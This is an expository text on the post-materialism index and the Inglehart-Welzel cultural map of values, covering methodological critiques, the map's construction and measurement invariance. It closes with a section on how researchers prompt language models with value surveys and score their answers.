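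The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt made this argument in 1991. They and a colleague found that the share of post-materialists in eight European countries tended to rise with unemployment, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis implies. Inglehart's side replied that the relationship disappeared once the analysis included a steady upward trend, which they took to represent generational replacement. The critics answered that the trend could equally represent falling inflation and rising unemployment. Regression can't easily separate the effects of several things that move steadily over the same few years.

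An experiment avoids this problem because all respondents answer under the same economic conditions. For *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999) posted a questionnaire in February 1996 to Canadians who had taken part in earlier national surveys. A random half received the standard battery, and the other half received a version in which "creating more jobs" replaced "fighting rising prices". Canadian prices were rising by only 1.6 per cent a year at the time, but 9.7 per cent of the workforce was unemployed.

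The change of one phrase raised the share of materialists from 25 to 38 per cent and lowered the share of post-materialists from 17 to 11 per cent. German surveys with a similar substitution gave similar results:

| Balance score | Prices version | Jobs version |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | −8 | −27 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | −14 | −35 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | −24 | −51 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | −9 | −37 |
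| Eastern Germany, 1997 | −22 | −50 |

The Canadian questionnaire also asked people how concerned they were about various issues, and their answers help to explain the shift. Among those more concerned about unemployment than inflation, the balance was −2 on the prices version and −37 on the jobs version. Among those equally concerned about both, it was −16 and −11, a difference that could be sampling error. So the substitution mattered most for people who worried more about unemployment, which the standard battery leaves out.

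In 1997 the German interviewers gave both versions to the same people, about 15 minutes apart. Of 982 western Germans who answered the prices version first, roughly 320 moved towards the materialist end on the jobs version and only about 45 moved the other way. Careless answering would have produced more even numbers. Of those classed as post-materialists on the prices version, 69 per cent were classed differently on the jobs version.

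Inglehart and Abramson's most important reply, in *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999), was that a comparison of two questions in 1996 cannot show why answers changed between the 1970s and the 1990s. They were right, because if the jobs version had also scored 20 points lower than the standard battery in 1976, both would have recorded the same trend. Nobody compared the two versions then. But people had more reason to worry about prices in 1976, so the two scores would probably have been closer together. If so, the standard battery overstates how far people moved towards postmaterialism afterwards.

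They also pointed to eastern Germany, where unemployment was about 19 per cent in April 1997, compared with 8.4 per cent in the west. If unemployment inflates the index, eastern Germans should have looked more post-materialist than western Germans. But on the prices version, only 9 per cent of them were post-materialists on average, compared with 16 per cent in the west.

The comparison doesn't settle much, because eastern Germans had also grown up poorer and under a different regime, and because in the table the jobs version lowered their scores at least as much as those of western Germans.

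Inglehart and Abramson reported that a substantial shift towards post-materialism remained after they allowed for inflation, and that rising unemployment had partly offset the effect of falling inflation. On this account, unemployment makes people more materialist, as the scarcity hypothesis implies. Two other critics of the theory, Duch and Taylor, provided some support for this. *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (1993) analysed eight countries separately and found the positive link between unemployment and post-materialism, which contradicts the scarcity hypothesis, only in Germany. The link was negative in Belgium and the Netherlands.

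The experiments still give good reason to distrust simple comparisons across decades. Changing one phrase moved the balance score by about 20 points, roughly as much as the score rose in the six European countries between 1970 and 1992. The experiments weaken comparisons between generations much less, because young and old answered the same question in the same year. The gap between them was also already wide in 1970, well before the unemployment of the 1980s.

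### Would random answers look the same?

If respondents picked their two goals at random, only a third would choose two materialist or two post-materialist goals, because one of the three goals left after the first choice is of the same kind as the first.

*Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index* (Davis and Davenport, 1999) compared American answers with this kind of baseline. It found that a person's first choice barely helped predict the second, and that the pattern of answers had over time become harder to distinguish from chance. In a telephone survey of 1,009 adults in Michigan, the first choice also varied with the order in which interviewers read the goals, as it might if many people had no firm opinion.

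Inglehart and Abramson objected that the baseline treats all four goals as equally popular. If they are not, chance would no longer produce matching pairs one-third of the time. The German surveys by Clarke and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. In western Germany in 1996, 41 per cent of those who answered the standard battery put order first, 24 per cent more say, 18 per cent prices and 17 per cent free speech. Suppose people choose both goals in proportion to this popularity, regardless of whether the two are of the same kind. The share choosing order and then prices would be 0.41 × 0.18/0.59, or 12.5 per cent, where 0.59 is the combined popularity of the three goals left after order. Another 0.18 × 0.41/0.82, or 9 per cent, would choose prices and then order. That makes 21.5 per cent materialists, and the same calculation gives about 10 per cent post-materialists. The survey found 30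 per cent materialists and 16 per cent post-materialists.

| Respondents choosing two goals of the same kind | Expected from popularity alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Western Germany, 1996 | 32% | 46% |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 32% | 43% |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | 29% | 46% |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | 30% | 40% |

All four samples have more matching pairs than popularity explains, so these answers were not random. But the structure is fairly weak. The western result for 1996 is what we would see if one person in five always chose two goals of the same kind and everyone else followed popularity. Germany may also be a favourable case. When Davis and Davenport compared seventeen countries, people who had put a post-materialist goal first were most likely to choose a second one in the Netherlands and Germany, and least likely in Nigeria and South Africa.

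Random answering cannot explain the age gap. It pulls a group's balance score towards zero, yet the oldest Europeans in 1970 scored about −42. If a third of both young and old respondents answered at random, a true gap of 60 points between them would shrink to 40 in the results.

Davis and Davenport also complained that the index could not predict people's opinions on political and social issues. Inglehart and Abramson replied that some of the opinions Davis and Davenport had chosen had nothing to do with the theory. When they analyzed an American survey from the early 1990s themselves, they found most of the relationships they expected, even after controlling for age, education, class, income, gender and left-right position. The twelve-item battery predicted opinions better than the four-item one. A longer battery should do better if each answer contains some information and a lot of noise,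 because combining more answers cancels out more of the noise.

The longer battery has critics too. If a single preference for materialist or post-materialist goals lies behind all twelve items, people who favor one kind of goal in one set of four should also favor it in the other two. In *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999), Davis, Kathleen Dowley and Brian Silver tested this in 42 societies and described the correlations between the sets as nearly random. Of 124 correlations, 54 were between 0.20 and 0.35, nine were barely above zero and three were negative.

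"Nearly random" is a harsh description of a correlation of 0.25, particularly since ranking tends to lower such correlations, but 0.25 is still low for a measure of individuals. By a standard formula, the combined score from three sets with an average correlation r has a reliability of 3r/(1 + 2r). When r is 0.25, the reliability is 0.5, which means half of the variation between people's scores would be noise.

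### The same people, years later

The socialisation hypothesis implies that adults mostly keep their values, so people who answer the battery twice should give similar answers. van Deth (1983), in *The persistence of materialist and post-materialist value orientations*, checked this with 569 Dutch people interviewed in 1974 and again in 1979. Most of those who began as materialists or post-materialists were classed as mixed in 1979. He blamed this mainly on unreliable answers, arguing that the battery asks about large political issues, which mean little to people with no interest in politics.

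Two interviews cannot show whether he was right, because a changed answer may reflect a changed mind or a careless reply. A third interview helps tell these apart, because answers should grow less alike over time if people really change their minds, but should be about as similar after eleven years as after five if people are merely careless.

A little algebra makes this precise. Call the reliability of the answers *q*, and let *s* and *t* be the correlations between people's true values at the first and second interviews and at the second and third. If reliability is constant, errors are unrelated and change happens step by step, the correlations between the observed answers are:

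- first and second interviews: *qs*
- second and third interviews: *qt*
- first and third interviews: *qst*

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the last gives *q*, the reliability of the answers. Suppose the observed correlations are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.405 (invented figures). Then *q* is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.405 = 0.5, and *s* and *t*, the stability of the underlying values between interviews, are both 0.9. The values have barely moved, even though the answers look unstable. If the answers were perfectly reliable and the first two correlations were still 0.45, the correlation between the first and third interviews would be only about 0.20.

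When van Deth (1989) added a third wave of interviews from 1985, he came to a much more favourable conclusion, describing the underlying dimension as remarkably stable. In *Intragenerational stability of postmaterialism in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States*, de Graaf, Hagenaars and Luijkx (1989) corrected two-wave panels for the effects of ranking and for quirks of individual items. They too found strong stability in adulthood, especially among Americans and the Dutch.

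Panels probably make people look somewhat more stable than they are. *Who's to blame for survey instability*, a paper on the general problem, points out that researchers will underestimate instability if the people who stay in a panel are steadier than those who drop out. Van Deth's explanation suggests this could matter here, since people with little interest in politics may be both the least consistent and the most likely to refuse another interview.

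A panel can also show a strong correlation between people's earlier and later scores despite large temporary swings in the country's average. If inflation lowered everyone's score by the same amount, people would keep their places relative to one another and the correlation would not change.

### Economic worries, or order against liberty?

An index can be stable and still be mislabelled. From 1979 onwards, the political scientist Scott Flanagan argued that Inglehart had combined two different things. In his view, the goal of fighting rising prices is about the economy, while keeping order, giving people more say and protecting free speech belong on a separate scale from authoritarian to libertarian values. People at the authoritarian end want discipline and respect for authority, while those at the libertarian end want personal freedom and a voice in decisions.

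The distinction matters for people whose economic and political priorities do not match. A comfortable landowner may want strict policing and not worry about prices. He will choose order, find no second goal that suits him, and be classed as "mixed". A poor trade unionist who wants low prices and more say in government is also classed as "mixed", although the two men agree on almost nothing.

Inglehart's own data from 1970 fit Flanagan's reading quite well. If there were only one dimension, the mixed groups should have held similar views. But approval of the student demonstrations was much lower among those who chose order and free speech than among those who chose prices and more say. Choosing order went with disapproval in a way that choosing prices did not. (Demonstrations are a kind test for Flanagan, since they are so directly about order and liberty.)

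Most of his evidence came from Japan. In election studies from 1967 and 1976, people with traditional values were more likely than libertarians to support the governing Liberal Democratic Party, while materialism, as he measured it, made no difference to the vote. He also sorted 21 items from a 1984 survey of 800 university-educated Japanese into libertarian, materialist and authoritarian groups.

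Inglehart replied that the authoritarian component was peculiar to Japan and that some goals had changed meaning in translation. "A less impersonal, more humane society", for instance, had become something like "a society with more harmonious human relations". He also objected that Flanagan asked people whether they liked discipline or frugality, when the theory is about what they put first.

The claim that only Japan is different has not held up well. Stefan Sacchi defended the use of rankings but found two or even three dimensions in the twelve-item battery, with a similar structure in every country he examined. *Global attitude measurement*, a test of the World Values Survey's version, also concluded that the items do not measure a single trait.

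This leaves the trend intact but makes its cause less certain, because a public's score can rise either when fewer people worry about prices or when more people value liberty over order. Prosperity might explain both changes, but schools, churches or political events could also change attitudes to authority without making anyone feel more secure.

Flanagan doubted that the answers reflected lasting values. In surveys he compared, the share of respondents who chose more say as one of their two goals rose from 32 per cent in 1976 to 70 per cent in 1980, while the share of materialists fell from 38 to 14 per cent. Generational replacement cannot work that fast, so he concluded that people were responding to their circumstances at the time.

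### Schooling, inflation and youth

Duch and Taylor also thought the battery measured attitudes to democracy. Giving people more say and protecting free speech are democratic principles, and people with more schooling have had more opportunity to learn to value them.

For each respondent in their European surveys, they recorded the state of the national economy at the time of the survey and when the respondent was about eleven, then estimated how strongly each factor was related to the index. The figures below are standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the index score changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

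| | Individuals | Cohort averages |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.30 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Inflation at the time of the survey | −0.16 | −0.47 |
| Age | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| National income per head at about age 11 | −0.03 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Variation explained | 14% | 46% |

Education was most strongly related to an individual's score, and inflation to a cohort's average. National income in youth was almost unrelated to either, and among individuals its coefficient had the opposite sign to the one Inglehart's theory predicts. After Duch and Taylor controlled for education and current inflation, most of the difference between the post-war cohorts disappeared.

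Duch and Taylor (1994), in *A Reply to Abramson and Inglehart's "Education, Security, and Postmaterialism"*, reported results for the version of the analysis that included pre-war cohorts, which covered five countries. Education again had the strongest effect, at 0.28. National income during respondents' youth had no significant effect in four of the countries and a small positive effect in France.

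These results are good evidence that education and inflation matter, but weaker evidence that conditions in youth do not, for three reasons. National income is a crude measure of childhood security, because it gives a banker's son and a docker's son born in the same years the same figure. Income per head also rose fairly steadily after the war, so its effect is hard to separate from that of year of birth. And if secure families keep their children in school for longer, controlling for education removes part of the effect Inglehart was looking for.

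The coefficient for age has a similar problem. Duch and Taylor took it to mean that people become more materialist as they grow older. But their surveys covered only eleven years, so the older respondents were almost always the ones born earlier. The coefficient may therefore include the lasting difference between cohorts that Inglehart claimed. Later surveys support that interpretation, because cohorts did not become more materialist as they aged.

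Duch and Taylor's most striking figure is a correlation of −0.96 between post-materialism and economic growth during a person's youth, calculated across five age groups in a 1990 survey of the European part of the Soviet Union. The youngest group had grown up with the slowest growth and was the most post-materialist. But with only five groups, almost anything that rose or fell steadily over those years would produce a correlation close to 1 or −1. The scarcity hypothesis concerns the level of wealth, and because growth had slowed but was still positive on the figures they used, the youngest had grown up in a somewhat richer country than their elders.

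Information about respondents' own families should provide a better test, but it has not settled the matter, and the link to childhood remains the least well supported part of the theory. In 1996 Abramson and Inglehart used surveys from six countries and reported that parents' circumstances explained more of the variation in values than education did. The political scientist Paul Warwick objected that this result came entirely from forcing the regression line through zero, an unusual choice. Houtman, in *Melvin Kohn, Ronald Inglehart en de verklaring van cultureel conservatisme*, used a representative Dutch sample and rejected the claim that growing up in affluence leads to post-materialism.

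### Individuals and populations

The four-item battery classifies individuals poorly. Many people would receive a different label if they answered again, or if the list mentioned jobs. Researchers can still use individual scores in a large survey to see whether post-materialists tend to vote or protest differently, but noise makes such relationships look weaker than they are.

Averages are much more dependable than individual scores, because random errors largely cancel out. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a balance score is about 4 points either way, while the gap between the youngest and oldest Europeans in 1970 was more than 40 points. The safest comparison is between groups in the same survey, who answer the same question in the same economy. Even then, their scores could differ because one group worries more about unemployment and the other about prices.

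Comparing one population at different times is riskier, because inflation or a goal missing from the index can push everyone's answers in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. For example, *Same old, same old*, a study of surveys from 1990 to 2017, found that Dutch people increasingly put materialist goals first, and linked this to renewed economic instability and cultural insecurity. The index alone cannot show whether their basic values had changed or whether the same values led to different choices in harder times.

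It also helps to publish more than the balance score. Suppose materialists fall from 20 to 10 per cent of a country's population and post-materialists fall from 30 to 25 per cent. The balance rises from +10 to +15 even though post-materialists make up a smaller share of the population. Clarke and colleagues report that the balance was misleading in this way in 33 of 128 year-to-year changes in eight Western countries.

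The share of people choosing each of the four goals is even more informative. *Postmaterialism in world societies* found that the priority people gave to order or prices matched social and economic conditions in their country, even where the combined index made little sense. Readers can then see whether a rise in post-materialism came from fewer people choosing prices, which may only mean that inflation has fallen, or from fewer people choosing order.

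## How did one scale become part of a two-dimensional map of the world's values?

Comparing dozens of countries, Inglehart found that publics with more post-materialists were happier, more trusting, more willing to sign petitions and more tolerant of homosexuality. He came to see the post-materialism index as one indicator of a wider shift from survival to self-expression values. Attitudes to religion, authority, family and nation followed a different pattern, so he made them a second dimension. He and the German political scientist Christian Welzel developed the cultural map, which places each country on both dimensions.

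### Why one scale was not enough

The scarcity hypothesis explains why anxious people want order and low prices. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, extended it to how people treat one another. When resources are scarce, they argued, people see foreigners as rivals and cling to familiar rules about sex and family. Once people take survival for granted, they can tolerate diversity and may even come to enjoy it.

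If that is right, answers on apparently unrelated subjects should be correlated. In 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s, a public's survival values correlated at 0.86 with the belief that men make better political leaders than women, and at 0.78 with not recycling. Neither question is used to calculate the survival score, so these correlations don't come from how the score is constructed.

Religion fit less neatly on the single scale. Inglehart and Welzel argued that this was because modernisation has two stages. When people leave farms for factories, religion and tradition lose authority, but factory work still demands discipline and conformity. When they move into services, their jobs require more independent judgement, and self-expression values spread. Secular-rational values correlated at 0.61 with the share of a country's workers in industry and at only 0.19 with the share in services.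 Self-expression values correlated at −0.21 with the industry share and 0.73 with the services share.

The second dimension separates countries that would look similar on a single scale. Americans value self-expression, as people in other rich countries do, but are far more religious and more traditional. Russians are much more secular than Americans but rank among the publics most concerned with survival.

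Correlations between countries cannot show that a country's values will change when its economy does. The collapse of the Soviet Union offered a better test. Incomes and life expectancy fell or stagnated in the successor states during the 1990s, but people kept their education. Most of these publics moved back towards survival and traditional values, whereas self-expression values should have kept spreading if schooling alone drove them. The loss of security explains the shift towards survival values well, but the return to traditional values may owe as much to the end of governments that had discouraged religion.

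### The ten questions

Inglehart's 1997 map used 22 questions and left out any country that had skipped one of them. He and Welzel therefore cut the list to ten questions that interviewers had asked in the same form in every wave since 1981. They chose the ten for their availability and thought other questions might have measured the dimensions better. The shorter list seems to have lost little, since the short and long versions of each dimension correlate at 0.95 or more.

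The list still had gaps. For example, the 1981 American and Australian surveys left out the four-item battery, so Inglehart and Welzel used answers from 1980 election studies instead.

| Answer | Loading, countries | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional (the opposite answer is secular-rational)** | | |
| God is very important in my life | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 | 0.61 |
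| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| I am very proud of my nationality | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be a good thing | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival (the opposite answer is self-expression)** | | |
| Materialist choices on the post-materialism index | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| I am not very happy | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| I have not signed a petition and would not | 0.74 | 0.54 |
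| You have to be very careful about trusting people | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of a question's variation that the dimension accounts for. Among countries, the survival dimension accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in the post-materialism index (0.87²) but only 21 per cent in trust. The index is therefore the best single predictor of a country's horizontal position, and trust is a weak one.

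### How ten answers become two dimensions

The technique is easiest to follow with only two questions, such as the importance of God and national pride. Each country is a dot on a chart with one question on each axis. Religious publics also tend to be proud of their nation, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud that runs diagonally across the chart. The first principal component is the line along the length of that cloud, and a country's position on it gives most of the information in its two answers. The second component is a line at a right angle to the first, and a country's position on it gives the rest.

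The first component accounts for more of the total variation when the answers are more strongly correlated. For two questions with equal variance and a positive correlation r, its share is (1 + r)/2, which is 80 per cent if r is 0.6 and 50 per cent if the answers are uncorrelated.

With ten questions, the cloud has ten dimensions and nobody can draw it, but the calculation is the same. A computer finds the direction in which the dots are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at a right angle to the first, and so on. These directions are called components, and researchers keep the first two and discard the other eight.

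Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it assumes that a few hidden dimensions cause the answers, and it is meant to exclude whatever is peculiar to each question. Principal component analysis only summarises the answers, without that assumption. Inglehart and Welzel describe their method as factor analysis, while replications of the map use principal components.

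Researchers can then rotate the two axes, like turning a sheet of transparent graph paper laid over the dots. This changes what the axes stand for but doesn't move any country relative to the others. The usual method, varimax, picks the angle at which each question comes closest to loading on only one axis. Without rotation, the main dimension would run from the lower left of the map to the upper right, from poor and religious publics to rich and secular ones. That looks a lot like a single scale of development, and several researchers, including Welzel, have since suggested that one dimension may be enough.

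### From answers to a point on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map so that they could place language models on it. They combined the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, which gave them answers from 393,536 people in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Standardise each answer, by subtracting the average for all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation. Answers on a four-point scale and a ten-point scale then count equally.
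2. Calculate two rotated component scores for each person. Here PC1 is the survival versus self-expression dimension and PC2 the traditional versus secular-rational one.
3. Convert the scores to the map's usual units, with x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
4. Average the results for each country in each survey year, then average the years.

Five countries, including Egypt and Qatar, dropped out because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there.

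Suppose a very small country has three adults, with these invented component scores:

| | PC1 | PC2 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adult | 1.20 | 0.30 | 2.55 | 0.47 |
| Second adult | 0.50 | −0.60 | 1.29 | −0.98 |
| Third adult | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.56 | −1.46 |
| **Country** | **0.60** | **−0.40** | **1.47** | **−0.65** |

For the first adult, x is 1.81 × 1.20 + 0.38, or 2.55. The country's point is (1.47, −0.65), towards the lower right of the map, where publics are fairly traditional but value self-expression. Applying the formulas to the country's average scores gives the same point.

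Suppose an earlier survey had put the country at (1.07, −0.85). Its final position would be the average of the two surveys, (1.27, −0.75). In a country that is changing quickly, this average lags behind what people currently think.

The formulas also stretch the horizontal axis about 12 per cent more than the vertical one (1.81/1.61). When researchers measure straight-line distances on the map, a difference of one standard deviation in self-expression therefore counts slightly more than the same difference in secular values.

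### What two numbers leave out

The map summarises countries well but individuals rather poorly. When Inglehart and Welzel analysed national averages, the two dimensions accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between countries in answers to the ten questions, 46 per cent from the traditional versus secular-rational dimension and 25 per cent from the other. Among individuals, the two dimensions accounted for only 39 per cent, and Tao and colleagues found the same figure in their newer data. Any two components would account for about 20 per cent even if the ten questions were completely unrelated.

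Inglehart and Welzel attribute the difference to random errors in individual answers. The figure of 71 per cent covers only these ten questions, not everything on which cultures differ, and they had selected the questions for their fit with the two dimensions.

Two countries can have the same x-coordinate even if their publics answer the survey questions differently. One public might be trusting and happy but hostile to homosexuality, while another is tolerant of it but distrustful and unhappy. If these differences offset each other, the two countries get the same score. A reader who wants to know how a public views any one of these subjects has to look up its answers to that question.

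Plotting each country as a single point also hides disagreement within it. Inglehart and Welzel (2010) defended national averages in *Changing Mass Priorities*, arguing that basic values vary far more between societies than within them. On their map for 2005–07, an oval showing the typical spread of opinion within a country covers only a tiny part of the chart.

That is hard to reconcile with the formulas above. Component scores normally have a standard deviation of 1, so the rescaled scores of all respondents together have a standard deviation of 1.81 on the horizontal axis. Even if half of the variance lay between countries, which would be a lot for survey answers, the standard deviation within a typical country would be about 1.3 (1.81/√2). Many pairs of countries are closer together than that. Their averages may still differ reliably, but a country's point is a poor estimate of any particular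 citizen's position.

### Emancipative values

In his 2013 book *Freedom Rising*, Welzel proposed a different measure, the index of emancipative values. It is meant to capture how strongly people claim authority over their own lives and how far they grant others the same right. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, lists its twelve items, which form four groups:

- **Autonomy:** wanting children to learn independence and imagination, and not choosing obedience.
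- **Choice:** accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- **Equality:** rejecting the claims that education matters more for boys, that men should come first when jobs are scarce, and that men make better political leaders.
- **Voice:** giving priority to free speech, more say in government, and more say at work and in the community.

The voice items are three of the post-materialist goals from the twelve-item battery, so post-materialism now makes up a quarter of the index. The index no longer includes happiness, trust or petitions. Dropping them makes it easier to interpret, since being happy is not obviously a value.

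Welzel also regrouped some of the remaining questions. The cultural map puts abortion on its vertical axis and homosexuality on its horizontal one, but Welzel groups them together. This seems more natural, because both questions are about whether people should be free to decide about their own sexual lives.

The index is a simple average, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. If each group is scored from 0 to 1, someone with 0.9 for choice, 0.9 for equality, 0.4 for autonomy and 0.2 for voice gets 0.6 overall, the same as someone with 0.6 for all four.

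### Do the questions mean the same thing everywhere?

Both the map and Welzel's index assume that people in different countries understand the questions in the same way. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it in three stages. Thermometers from different factories would have to pass similar tests before we could use them to decide which of two cities is hotter. They must all respond to temperature rather than humidity (configural invariance), their degrees must be the same size (metric invariance), and their zeros must agree (scalar invariance). For a survey, the configural stage requires the same questions to group together in every country, and a fair comparison of national averages requires all three stages.

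In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested both of the map's dimensions and Welzel's newer measures on World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Sokolov points out that their test covered only four of the ten cultural zones into which Welzel divides the world, represented three of those zones with a single country each, and used a modified version of the emancipative index.

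Sokolov then tested the full index across all ten zones and found that it failed even the configural stage. In every zone, at least one item was almost unrelated to its group or related to it in the wrong direction. Only the choice items, which cover divorce, abortion and homosexuality, passed. He found that answers to these items were comparable across all the countries in the survey, using a method that tolerates small differences between countries.

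Newer data also show differences within a single region. In *Shared and Divergent Value Structures in Southeast Asia*, Bañez (2026) analysed six countries separately, including Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines, and found that the loadings of some items varied between countries.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that such tests apply the wrong standard. They accept that the items may correlate only weakly among individuals, but they want to describe societies, and the items correlate strongly among national averages. They also see the index as a sum of different achievements, not a measure of one hidden quantity that causes all the answers. A cost-of-living index similarly adds up rent and bread, whose prices need not move together. They would judge the index by how well it predicts other things. By their count, their value measures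 explain 60 to 80 per cent of the differences between about 100 countries in development, cultural heritage and the performance of institutions.

Sokolov's answer to the point about averages is the most important part of the dispute. He divides a survey response into three parts:

response = true view + country error + personal error

Averaging over a thousand people removes most of the personal error but not the country error, which a bad translation or a national habit of answering can introduce into everyone's response. For example, suppose two publics have the same favourable view of something, worth 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in one country tend to choose the end of a scale and people in the other avoid it, the averages could approach 4 and 3, a gap of almost a full point even though the two publics agree.

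Country errors can also inflate the strong correlations that Welzel and Inglehart rely on, since the same habit affects many questions. When Sokolov corrected the choice scores for such errors, their correlation with willingness to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44. He acknowledges that this change is modest, but choice was the only component he could correct. The others had failed the configural test, and their errors may well be larger.

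Inglehart and Welzel had good evidence that the surveys are reliable. In 22 countries, the share of people who said they never or practically never attended religious services correlated at 0.97 with the share in a separate European survey. However, a badly translated question can produce equally consistent answers, and a question about church attendance is much easier to translate than one about "respect for authority".

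Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance?* (2021) that the problem of measurement non-invariance is overstated. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that several of their key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong, and used two examples to show that ignoring non-invariance can substantially distort conclusions.

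The critics have the better case on comparing countries. A measure can predict national wealth very well and still be biased, particularly if the bias varies with wealth, as it would if people with less schooling found the questions harder to follow. The cost-of-living analogy doesn't answer the critics either, because even a basket of unrelated goods has to contain the same goods in both places. Still, translation is unlikely to explain why 98 per cent of people in some countries call God very important in their lives and only 3 per cent do in others. Large distances on the map probably reflect real differences in values, but wording or habits of response may account for small ones.

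### Have national values converged?

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), which announced the current version of the map, says that as populations grow richer and better educated, their descendants move from the lower left of the map to the upper right. It describes humanity as a whole as undergoing an "emancipatory moral progression". If all countries are moving towards the same part of the map, one might expect them to become more alike.

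Countries' values have become less alike. The World Values Survey included 40 questions about values in all seven waves from 1981 to 2022, and 76 countries took part at least twice. One measure of divergence is how widely countries' average answers to a question are spread in each wave. This spread tended to grow on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about emancipative values, rising 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience.

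In their countries' first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18 per cent in Australia and risen to 49 per cent in Pakistan. More often, countries diverged because one group changed while another did not. On the seven questions with the greatest divergence, averages in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more emancipative, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

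Part of the widening may come from the scale itself. If almost every public starts near "never justifiable", their averages cannot differ much until some of them move. Changes in the list of countries are a less likely explanation, because values also diverged among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. In a fixed group of 33 countries, however, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not clearly change after that.

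This does not contradict Inglehart and Welzel's finding that countries keep their relative positions on the map. From one wave to the next, national scores correlate at 0.95 on the survival dimension and 0.92 on the traditional one. But a high correlation doesn't show whether the gaps between countries have changed. If three countries score 1, 2 and 3 in one survey and 1, 3 and 5 in the next, the correlation is perfect even though the gaps have doubled.

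Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, have grown more alike in their values. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, but geographical closeness predicts similarity much better than it did in the 1980s. Inglehart and Welzel never expected a uniform world culture, because they thought a society's religious and historical traditions have a lasting effect on its values.

Hong Kong and Canada are a harder case for Inglehart's theory. Both had incomes of about $25,000 per head in 2000 and roughly double that by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. Inglehart could reply that older people in Hong Kong had grown up much poorer than Canadians of the same age. That would explain why Hong Kong started lower, but it makes the widening gap harder to explain, because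 if childhood security were the main influence, generational replacement should have changed Hong Kong faster than Canada.

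## How are value surveys given to a language model and scored?

Researchers put a survey question into a prompt, collect the model's answer and score it by the rules they would use for a person. The score depends on whose values the prompt asks about and on how the researchers extract the answer. On the post-materialism item, changing only the method can turn a 3 into a 2.5. Some studies have replaced the item with a different question or left it out.

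### Three things a researcher may want to know

A study of a model's values can be about any of these:

- **Default answers:** what the model answers when the prompt names no country or group.
- **Estimates of a named public:** how, according to the model, Thai or Danish adults would answer.
- **Values in use:** which priorities appear when the model does ordinary work, such as drafting a speech about a city's budget.

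A model could put free speech first in its default answer, estimate correctly that Thai adults put order first, and still write budget speeches that are mostly about policing. Only the estimate can be marked right or wrong, by comparing it with a survey of Thai adults.

Survey questions measure a model's default answers and estimates, but may reveal little about the values it shows in use. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers correlate with its behaviour, as people's do. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, using realistic scenarios.

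### One question, reworded

Researchers usually keep the survey question and change the sentence before it when they want a model to answer for a named public rather than give its default answers. In that sentence, Tao and colleagues describe an imaginary respondent, while Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, describe a whole population.

| | Tao and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues |
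|---|---|---|
| No country | "You are an average human being" | "Consider a population of adults" |
| Thailand | "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand" | "Consider adults living in Thailand" |

The prompt then lists the four goals in nearly the same words that interviewers use. Tao and colleagues request two numbers separated by a comma, so "4,2" means free speech is the first choice and more say in government is the second.

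Neither of the wordings without a country is really a question about the model's own view. A model could reasonably take a question that mentions an "average human being" to be about humanity. In that case "4,2" would be a poor answer, because only about 8 per cent of the people with a valid score in the 2010–14 World Values Survey file chose both post-materialist goals. But the model may also have ignored the description and given its usual answer. We can't tell which happened from the reply alone.

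Some survey questions make sense only if the respondent has a country. Tao and colleagues asked models how proud they were "to be your nationality" without giving them a nationality. Daryani and colleagues left the national pride question out of the version of their survey that didn't specify a country.

### Three ways to get an answer

The simplest method is to ask for a single reply, as an interviewer would. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Repeating a prompt would have given almost the same reply, so they asked each question once in each of ten wordings ("typical person", "world citizen" and so on) and averaged the results. A researcher who wants a distribution of replies can raise the temperature and ask the same question many times.

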